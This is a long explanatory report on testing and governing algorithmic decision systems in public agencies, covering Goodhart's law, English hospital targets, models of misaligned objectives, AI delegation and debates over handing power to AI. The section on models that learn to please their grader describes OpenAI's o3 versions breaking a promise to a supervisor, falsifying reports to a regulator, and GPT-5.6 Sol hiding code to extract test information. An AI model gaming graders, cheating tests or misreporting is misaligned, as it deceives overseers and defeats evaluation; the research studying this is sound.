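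To test which side reasons better, a comparison should also give both the same information. Some laboratory experiments do this by showing volunteers the same facts about defendants that a system uses. The results are mixed. In one study, volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool, but they learned after every guess whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. Volunteers without such feedback did considerably worse.

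Giving officials only the information the system has excludes whatever they learn by meeting someone, so the agency also needs to test officials under their usual conditions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom improved on an algorithm's recommendations while others made them worse. The better judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. Extra information can therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on the official, and with so few judges the reasons are uncertain.

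The comparison should include the outcomes officials care about as well as the system's target. An agency can ask officials before the test what they weigh, and then record it. For bail, this might include violence, lost jobs and harm to defendants' children. Some aims, such as treating young defendants as less to blame, are not outcomes. The agency has to decide whether it shares those aims before it counts officials' departures from the score as errors.

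Finally, the agency should test the system in the role it will have. If the system will give advice, the test has to include the people who receive it, because a test of accuracy alone would miss how the advice changes their decisions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk estimate lowered the chance of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent.

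Testing the system only as advice is not enough if officials will lose the power to override it, as happened in Australian aged care. In Dane County, giving judges the score left the share of people facing cash bail at about 25 percent. If judges had been required to follow the system's recommendation, the share would have been about 36 percent.

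## Testing what happens when a measure is optimised hard

Even a fair comparison with officials shows only how a system performs during the test. If the system scores better, the agency will probably start to judge itself by the same measure. Staff will then look for ways to raise the score, and the software will be optimised to raise it too. Some of the resulting changes will do nothing for the public, so a measure that was a good guide to welfare may become a poor one.

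### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, link Goodhart's law to Britain's failure to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that when people rely more heavily on a social indicator to make decisions, they feel more pressure to falsify it, and the indicator becomes more likely to damage the very activity it tracks.

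Goodhart's law is about a measure becoming less informative, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the service being measured. If teachers spend the year preparing pupils for one exam, a ministry learns less from the results about what pupils know. If the pupils also miss history and science lessons, their education gets worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so the top scorers will on average have been lucky as well as good. Suppose 100 equally skilled surgeons each perform 100 operations a year, and every patient has a 2 percent risk of dying. By chance, about 13 of the surgeons will have no deaths and about five will have five or more. A hospital that hires the 13 can expect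 each of them to have about two deaths the following year, the same as any other surgeon in the group.

Choosing the highest scorers on a noisy measure favours those who were lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because a statistician can allow for luck. For example, if noise accounts for half the variance in schools' scores, a school 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. That correction works well when errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem is much worse when huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. A higher score can then go with a worse result among the very highest scorers.

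Suppose an employment agency ranks 10,000 training providers by their reported results, and ten of them have invented figures that put them at the top. If the agency renews contracts with the best-scoring half, the ten frauds make up only 0.2 percent of the providers it keeps. If it instead gives all the work to the top ten, every provider it hires is a fraud. The measure is the same in both cases, but the agency relies on it much more heavily in the second.

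Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. A home care agency might find that, among visits of 30 to 60 minutes, shorter visits lead to no more falls than longer ones. A scheduling system that maximises the number of visits could then cut them to ten minutes, too short for a carer to cook a meal or help someone wash. RAND's estimate of how distance affected fires had a similar weakness because it used records from before the station closures.

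In causal Goodhart, raising the measure breaks its connection with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose results are correlated partly because both reward general skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, results on one test become a poorer guide to results on the other. A teacher who changes the marks raises the measure without any learning. The same can happen when training a language model. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, if informative answers tend to be long, a system that scores answers may learn to favour length, and the model will then write longer answers that are no better.

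The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves other people who have their own aims. England once had a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that because of the target, many practices refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Practices could meet the target this way while making it harder for patients to arrange a visit for the following week.

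### English hospitals under targets

From 2001, the English health service gave each hospital and ambulance organisation a public star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. A few targets, mainly for waiting times, mattered most, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the approach "targets and terror" and collected evidence of its successes and side effects.

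| Target | Reported result | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The lowest figures rose from about 40% to nearly 70% in three years | A third of ambulance organisations had "corrected" some times to under 8 minutes |
| Treat emergency patients within 4 hours | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% to 5.3% between 2002 and 2004 | Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them in time |
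| Shorten the wait for a first eye appointment | One large hospital met the target | It had cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years |

At least some of the gains were real. The National Audit Office found that patients were more satisfied after emergency waits fell. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, between 10 and 22 percent of people on hospital waiting lists in March 2003 had waited more than a year, while England reported almost nobody waiting that long. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach reduced waiting times in England.

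The official figures still exaggerated the improvement. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that they had seen 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had waited less than that. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and investigations found manipulation in between 7 and 33 percent of the organisations they examined, so how much of the reported gain was genuine is unknown. The targets probably shortened many waits and harmed some patients whose care no target covered. The 25 eye patients were harmed in this way, and the true number was probably higher.

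Human agencies therefore distort measures too, so Goodhart's law alone is no reason to prefer officials to software. But officials differ in how much they will distort a measure. One London hospital twice reported failures in its own transplant programme and suspended the work before the government intervened. Bevan and Hood worry that such honesty declines as people learn that it can hurt them. A system built only to maximise a score has no such honesty to restrain it. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the danger grows with the power applied to raising the measure, and a capable automated system can search far more ways to raise it than a hospital manager can.

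### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a system whose objective includes only some of what people value. The world has L attributes, and welfare U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the system an objective that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the system keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as possible.

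If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the score, so the state could not have been final. This happens even if the objective doesn't penalise the missing attributes, because they use resources that could raise the score.

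In a hypothetical example, people value a job centre for four things: how many claimants it places in work, how quickly it does so, how well the jobs suit them, and how it affects their health. Each gets a score of zero or more. Welfare is the sum of the four scores, and the centre's resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. Each further point therefore takes more resources, so raising a score from 3 to 4 uses 7 units but raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The system's objective includes only the scores for placements and speed.

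| Stage | Placements | Speed | Fit | Health | Rewarded pair | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Further optimisation | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the maximum | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At the start, the centre uses only 68 of its 100 units. If the system uses the spare 32 first, placements and speed improve without reducing fit or health, and welfare rises by a quarter. An evaluation at that stage would rightly call the system a success, but it would not show that further optimisation is safe. Once the spare units are used, each further gain in placements and speed, which the score rewards, reduces fit and health. The score keeps rising smoothly, so managers who watch only the score will see no sign that anything has changed.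 The last step in the table raises the score by 1 percent and cuts welfare by 12 percent.

People can end up better off even when the unnamed attributes are driven to their minimum. If all four scores had started at 1, welfare would have risen from 4 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people. Formally, for every welfare level u, the possible states with welfare of at least u must form a compact set, which here means that every attribute stays within finite limits. Second, an unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough.

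The first condition usually holds when pushing one attribute further brings smaller and smaller benefits for the resources used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the benefit per unit of resources an attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

In the job centre, an attribute's sensitivity equals 1 divided by twice its score. When all the scores are 5, the sensitivities are equal. When placements and speed reach 7 and the others fall to 1, a little extra staff time would do seven times as much good in fit or health as in placements or speed. If each extra point instead took the same staff time at every score, so that the four scores could add up to 20 in any combination, the system could move everything into placements and speed and welfare would stay at 20.

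A higher minimum also limits the damage. If the law guaranteed a score of at least 4 for both fit and health, the system would end with about 5.8 on each rewarded attribute, and welfare would be 19.7. With any minimum above 1, the final state is better than the starting point. In real job centres the minimum may be far below zero on this scale, because a claimant's health can get so bad that no number of quick placements would make up for it.

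### How accurate an objective has to be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite a review by Neth that criticised this restriction, and study other kinds of error in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train a system until its valuation of the world passes a test of agreement with human values, then let it optimise without limit. They call a valuation catastrophic if strong enough optimisation always reduces human value to the lowest possible level.

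One of their examples is a railway junction with two sets of points and so four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A system that assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the fourth is right about 75 percent of the settings and will still choose the collision.

If there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, a single error is enough to allow a catastrophe, even if the system agrees with people on 999 outcomes out of 1,000. A second theorem shows that if people consider some outcomes perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic system has to be wrong about all the perfect outcomes and at least one more. With 200 perfect outcomes in 1,000, it would have to be wrong about at least 201, so a test that limited errors to 20 percent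 would exclude every catastrophic valuation. An agency therefore has more room for error when people consider many outcomes perfect.

The problem is worse when outcomes vary continuously, as travel times and incomes do. Cross and colleagues prove that however strict the test, some catastrophic valuation will pass it. They construct one by adding a spike to the human valuation at the worst outcome, narrow enough that the result still passes.

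These theorems show that dangerous valuations exist but not how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues concede that the spike is unnatural, and they expect the most natural valuations to be well aligned if the test is strong. For an agency, a high rate of agreement on ordinary cases does not guarantee agreement on the unusual cases that a strong optimiser might find.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, concluding that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. The paper argues that training never produces a model that fully meets its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are incomplete and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective also never fully captures what its designers want. Whether these gaps do harm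 under heavy optimisation depends largely on how common very large errors are, as with the fraudulent training providers. Calculating this requires a complete mathematical description of the goal, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful.

Their point about the breaking point is convincing, since the job centre's score gives no warning of it. They have less support for treating the most harmful case as a plausible default, because the proofs they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. Even if nobody can predict a breaking point, people may be able to notice it soon after a system passes it. If the job centre surveyed claimants about their health every few months, it could see the decline and reverse course, provided the damage was not permanent.

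### Models that learn to please their grader

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the language models it studied too weak to manipulate their measure deliberately, but warned that later models might. Developers now train models on many tasks by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring each attempt. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

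*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The second copy's set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks. If the first copy used single quotation marks 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 points. The documents have to describe two opposed preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

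Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the rival was the leadership, users or a fictional European law. Preferences among those three rivals changed much less. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

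They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after each kind of training.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
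| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents gave the leadership the opposite preference to the grader's, so a model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. The late version broke its promise less often in that case, which is good evidence that it gave more weight to the grader than to the leadership. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

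The method is fairly reliable. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. But for the model trained to please users, it failed on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the training had not fully worked. On two models that other researchers had trained to cheat, the gap in the grader's favour grew from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

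These results come from unreleased versions of a model that is old by the standards of late 2026, mostly on programming tasks, so they do not show how a finished product behaves. But there are signs of related behaviour in newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model hid code in its submissions to extract information about the tests.

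This matters to an agency mainly when it evaluates a model. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that a model that aims to please graders may do well on alignment tests, so a good result no longer distinguishes it from a model that can be trusted without supervision. Suppose a benefits office uses such a model to write decisions, and auditors score the reasons it gives. The reasons might be careful where the model expects an audit and careless elsewhere. The office could check this by comparing decisions in cases that look likely to be audited with decisions in similar cases that do not.

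### Testing the remedies

An agency could update the objective as conditions change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, people inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the system a new objective or switch it off. At each inspection they should reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity. For the job centre, placements and speed were the right attributes to reward at the start, when they stood at 3 and the others at 5, but the agency should have stopped once all four reached 5.

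This remedy works only if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people inspect it. A system that ruined claimants' health for a tiny gain in placements could do serious harm before the first inspection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people cannot rule this out, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately, which also means gaining nothing from it. Someone must also measure fit and health, which the designers may have left out because they are hard to measure. A survey of a small sample may be enough, since the agency only needs to know whether fit and health are improving or worsening. In England, the patient survey revealed a gap that could not be seen in the hospitals' own figures.

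Another remedy is to include more of what people value in the objective. If the job centre's objective gave equal weight to placements, speed and fit, welfare would end at 17.3, above its starting point. Adding health with the same weight would keep welfare at 20. But a complete list with the wrong weights can still fail. If placements and speed counted twice as much as fit and health, welfare would end at 19.0, a small loss. If they counted ten times as much, it would end at 15.5, below its starting point.

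Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example is a system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If the two are weighted wrongly, the system may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. English hospitals had about 50 kinds of target, yet researchers found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

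Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that nobody can list all human values or assign them exact weights, but argues that language models absorb them from human writing without a list. This is a plausible account of what models learn, but they may not act on it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the late version of o3 mentioned that the leadership wanted honesty but still broke its promise.

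An agency can limit how far a system optimises a measure without having a perfect objective. If the job centre could stop the system from changing fit and health, every rise in the score would raise welfare, and the system would finish with all four scores at 5. But an agency would have to protect attributes it may not have thought of.

Cross and colleagues suggest a cruder limit called a quantiliser, a system that chooses at random from the best-scoring share of its options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the employment agency picked ten training providers at random from the top hundred. On average, it would hire one fraud instead of ten. It would also lose some quality, because honest providers in the top hundred are on average worse than the very best. If a hundred providers had invented their figures, all of the top hundred would be frauds, so the agency would have to choose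 from a wider group. Auditing some of the highest scorers, where frauds are concentrated, would help it decide how wide that group should be.

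## Deciding how much authority to hand over

An agency can limit what a system decides as well as how hard it optimises. A system might choose only the time of a home visit, or it might set the whole budget for home care. The more it decides, the more harm it does if its objective differs from people's own aims. Researchers have tried to calculate how much authority is safe, and political theorists disagree about whether good results could ever justify handing over the largest decisions.

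### A proof that an aligned government could exist

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, who measure social welfare with power means, ask when a society could trust a system to set such things as taxes and public spending. They call a system aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected future discounted social welfare, which is

E[w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …].

Here w₁ is social welfare after the first decision, w₂ after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later welfare count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the system decides once a year, welfare 22 years later counts about a tenth as much.

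Their proof relies on several assumptions:

- The same people make up the society throughout, and what they want never changes.
- People can judge a complete description of a possible future and report how well off they would be in it. The method also needs them to answer honestly.
- The system has a model of society that gives the probability of each result of each action.
- Society does not use the worst-off rule, because a poll of a sample could miss the one person who is worst off.

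The system plans by simulation. For each action open to it, it simulates possible futures, asks a sample of people to rate them, combines the ratings, and looks many steps ahead before choosing. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a system can come within any chosen distance ε of the best possible total if its model of society is accurate enough. For every state of society and every action, the model's error D must satisfy

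D < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8 × ΔW²).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the true probability of a result and p̂ the model's estimate, D is the sum of p × ln(p / p̂) over all possible results. ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals.

If each person's welfare can vary by 1 point and γ is 0.9, the total can vary by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 points. If society will tolerate losing 1 of those 10 points, the error must stay below 1 × 0.0001 / 800, or 1.25 in ten million.

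If a policy has a 50 percent chance of success, the model would have to estimate that chance at between 49.975 and 50.025 percent. Learning a probability that precisely from experience typically takes about four million trials, far more than any government could run of a tax reform. A model that gives zero probability to something that can happen, such as a new disease, fails completely, because its KL divergence is infinite.

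Even with a perfect model, the method would be impractical. By the paper's formulas, a planner with only two possible actions would have to simulate so many futures that the number is roughly 700 digits long. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system with a worse model might still govern well, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that governments could use such policies as their main tool for social decisions.

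### Barring destructive actions

Their more modest proposal lets any system make choices but blocks any choice that could ruin society's prospects. They call a state destructive if even the best policy could not achieve a chosen minimum of future welfare, ω, from there. A policy is safe if, with high probability, it takes only actions after which the best policy could still be expected to achieve ω.

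To apply this, the agency estimates the total welfare that could follow each action and blocks the action unless the estimate is at least

γω + U + α,

where U is the highest welfare a person can have and α is a margin for errors. In the earlier example, let welfare run from 0 to 1, so that totals run from 0 to 10, and set the minimum at 5. An action then needs an estimate of 5.5 plus the margin. Suppose polling and simulation add no error. If the model's worst mistake is to put a true 50 percent chance at 51 percent, the margin is 2 and an action needs 7.5. At 52 percent it needs 9.5. At 53 percent it needs 11.5, which is impossible, so the system can do nothing.

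This is far less demanding than the first theorem, but "safe" is a weak guarantee. It requires that a good policy could still repair the damage, not that the system will follow one. A system could cut home care every year and pass the test each time, as long as a better government could restore it. The test also uses averages, so an action with a 90 percent chance of leaving 9 points achievable and a 10 percent chance of leaving none would pass, because its average of 8.1 is well above the minimum of 5. An agency that wants to avoid ruin would need a separate limit on the probability of ruin.

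When the test blocks every action, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that society is then very probably not in a destructive state. But if a system that pays benefits stops, the payments stop too, unless officials are ready to take over.

### Guarding against a hostile system

An agency that cannot model society might still limit the damage from a system whose aims it doesn't know. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an official who delegates to an AI that either shares the official's goal or pursues the opposite. The official can fix how many people the AI selects and restrict what it knows about them.

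Suppose 900 claimants could take a training course that would help 400 of them and set back the other 500 by the same amount. Staff can't tell which claimants it would help, so they do best to enrol nobody. The table shows the number of people helped minus the number harmed.

| Who chooses | If the AI shares the goal | If it opposes the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff enrol nobody | 0 | 0 |
| AI picks 400 people, with full information | +400 | −400 |
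| AI picks 150 people, with full information | +150 | −150 |
| AI picks 150 people, with limited information | +150 | −50 |

In the last row, the official limits the records the AI sees so that at least a third of any group it picks would benefit from the course. Even if a hostile AI picks the 150 people, the course would help at least 50 of them.

A cap on numbers shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss from delegation equally, so on its own it doesn't improve the ratio of gain to loss. Limiting the information raises that ratio from 1:1 to 3:1. An official who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would score the three AI options at −100, −37.5 and +25, and would choose the last.

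When a course of action would help fewer than half of a group, the best restriction lets the AI learn as much as possible about who would benefit, but not about who would be harmed. When it would help most of the group, the reverse applies. Fudenberg and Liang also show that an official should rely on AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is closest to half. If only a tenth of a group would benefit, no restriction can ensure that more than a tenth of the people a hostile AI selects would benefit.

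In practice, it is hard to find records that reveal who would benefit from a treatment without also revealing who would suffer from it. Fudenberg and Liang let the official choose any limits on information, and leave later research to work out from real data which limits are achievable. They also consider only complete agreement or complete opposition between the system's aims and the official's. The system that ranked patients by cost was not designed to pick the wrong people, so their worst case is too pessimistic for an ordinary bad proxy. It is more relevant to a capable system whose aims nobody can verify.

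### Trading alignment for knowledge and options

People often delegate to experts who don't quite share their aims, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to delegate to an AI in this way. They weigh how well the system's values match the delegator's, how accurate its beliefs are, and how wide a range of options it has (its "reach").

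Handing a system every decision that might arise requires it to be almost perfectly aligned with the person handing them over. Once that person knew the system's beliefs and goals, they would have to agree with its ranking of the options. Handing over only one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement.

A funding decision adapted from one of the paper's examples shows how an AI system's values and knowledge combine. Suppose each project an office considers is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8. Staff who fund everything gain 2 per project on average. An AI system can do better because it learns one amount that each project is not worth. If it shared the office's values, it would refuse projects it knew were not worth 8, because those average −1, and it would gain 2.33 per project on average.

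Suppose the system overvalues every project by 4 half the time and undervalues every project by 3 the other half. When it overvalues them, it funds everything and gains 2. When it undervalues them, it funds only those for which it has ruled out −5, and gains 1.83. The average is 1.92, so the office should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their scores make the gap look much larger, partly because of an addition error. A smaller bias, such as undervaluing every project by 1, would have done no harm, because the system would make exactly the same choices as one with the office's own values.

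A system's ability to find more kinds of project can also make up for its bias. Suppose staff can find three kinds, with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67. They refuse the third kind and gain an average of 0.67 per project considered. A system with the same beliefs and values can find two more kinds, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If all five are equally common, it gains an average of 1.9. Even if it lost up to 1.2 per project by pursuing aims nobody else shares, the office would still be better off than with staff deciding. But the additional options may include much worse ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as something an AI could do that people could not.

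An agency rarely knows a system's bias or its options this precisely. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that it could learn by delegating some decisions, keeping others and comparing the results, though they accept that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Their method averages over the possibilities, while Fudenberg and Liang's official can give extra weight to the worst one. Averaging seems reasonable for small grants, where gains on some projects can offset losses on others, but a court that jails people has a stronger reason to guard against the worst case.

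### A defence of AI technocracy

In these models, somebody already has the authority to delegate and knows what to aim for. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, asks whether a society should let AI make policy at all. His case for it has three premises. The first is that society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find those values. The second is that governments should carry out the policies that best serve those values. The third is that, in certain areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies. If all three hold, AI should make policy in those areas, while people continue to set the goals.

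To examine the political questions separately from the technical ones, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" that takes in goals and constraints and produces better policies than human experts do. He doesn't believe that AI can do this yet. The box has made no known major errors, but nobody can explain how it reaches its decisions.

One objection is that people need to take part in politics to live well, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. Sætra replies that most citizens already leave policy to politicians and officials, and that some philosophers see more value in wealth and leisure.

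Another objection is that people will not accept a government in which they have no part. He answers that they would still debate society's goals, and that these debates might be easier to join than arguments about policy details. They could also help design the system. In a project called WeBuildAI, people helped design software for distributing donated food, which made the service more efficient and led people to see it as fairer.

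Sætra answers the objection that machines cannot be moral by pointing out that we already let software influence decisions such as bail. A machine without morals also has no moral character that power could corrupt.

Sætra concludes that such objections do not defeat AI technocracy if people control society's fundamental goals and keep mechanisms for control and backup. His appeal to existing practice is weak, because anyone who thinks machines should not affect people's liberty can also object to bail software. Separating goals from policies is a larger difficulty. Citizens might agree that they want both equality and prosperity, but a system that sets taxes has to know how much of one to give up for the other. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political. To keep people in control, the system would have to refer each important trade-off back to them, and the more often it did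 so, the less authority it would have.

Sætra himself supports the idea only to a limited extent. According to the University of Oslo, he has since argued that if democracy matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it, and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

### Handing over moral decisions

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Sætra in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including decisions about what is morally right, because it could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

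The argument about virtue is that an AI that thinks carefully about ethics and revises its values might recognise wrongs that most people ignore. The essay's examples include the suffering of wild animals and the possible mistreatment of digital minds, meaning software that can feel. Past societies waged needless wars, tortured prisoners and oppressed people for their race or sex, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake.

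The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions to an AI. There should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims. It should be good at moral philosophy, open to changing its values, stable in its preferences, and far more intelligent than people. It should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as running a company. The essay says that current AI lacks consistent and stable preferences, so it does not recommend transferring power now.

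Many people would prefer to take advice from such an AI and keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison would be fair if citizens and the AI, like chess players, had the same aim and differed only in skill, but citizens may use a veto because they want something else. A veto also protects people against disasters. If they wrongly block nine good decisions worth 1 point each but stop one disaster that would have lost them 20 points, they end up 11 points better off.

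The essay offers little evidence that AI would be virtuous. It describes current models as "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", but a model that had learned to please its graders would probably seem friendly too. The author accepts that the handover should wait until people are confident about alignment, so the rest of the argument depends on their being able to check it, which the author expects to be possible fairly soon after advanced AI arrives.

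The essay also proposes making an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This would protect people only if the AI obeyed the result and enough people still knew how to govern without it.

One objection is that the plan would disenfranchise humanity. The essay replies that digital minds could vastly outnumber people, so denying them political rights would exclude far more beings. This argument works only if software can have welfare, which nobody has established. The essay also suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI governed the rest of space. Finally, it argues that taking part in decisions may not matter in itself, only how good the decisions are, since we already elect representatives and deny children the vote.

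### Self-government

Many democrats argue that authority can be illegitimate even when its results are faultless. Sætra illustrates this view with a dictator who makes the best possible decisions. The dictator's authority may be effective, but on this view it is not legitimate if citizens have no political power.

A law applies even to people who think it is wrong, and they need some reason to obey it. If they had an equal say, they can at least accept that their opinion counted as much as anyone else's. If a system overrules them, the only reason they get is that its answer is better, which is exactly what they dispute. This problem is more serious if, as the essay for Forethought predicts, the AI's most important decisions are ones that people oppose.

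Republican political philosophers argue that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end at any time. By the same reasoning, people do not govern themselves if their welfare depends on a powerful system continuing to treat them well.

Making one's own decisions also has value, even when the decisions are bad. A competent adult may refuse an operation that doctors are sure would help. If control over one's own life is itself good for a person, losing it lowers welfare directly, and an agency should count that loss against delegation. People who see self-government as a right would object to delegation even if the welfare calculation still favoured the system.

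Elected governments already delegate many decisions, for example to courts and central banks. This shows that self-government is compatible with leaving decisions to others, but it also suggests that the delegation must be reversible. Voters can remove their representatives, and a legislature can change a central bank's powers. The objection from self-government is therefore weak against software that a council could replace next year, and very strong against a transfer of power that nobody could undo. Between these extremes, authority can become hard to take back without anyone deciding to give it up, for instance if an agency dismisses the staff who know how to do the work. Sætra worries about something similar, which he calls "AI creep".

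Democratic control does not guarantee good treatment either. Residents of the South Bronx could vote for the mayor of New York but still lost their fire stations. Benefit claimants are also usually a minority, and most voters may care more about lower spending than about wrongful rejections. A supporter of self-government can accept this and still think the remedy is to give claimants more say, through representatives or advisory councils, rather than to give a machine more power.

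### The company leaders' dispute

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies disagreed about whether people should eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought people would do so and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

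The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that two rivals, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he denied believing people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human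 free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Axios stood by its report. The report and the denial can both be accurate, because Amodei can reject a view that some of his employees hold. But The Straits Times notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks in his post.

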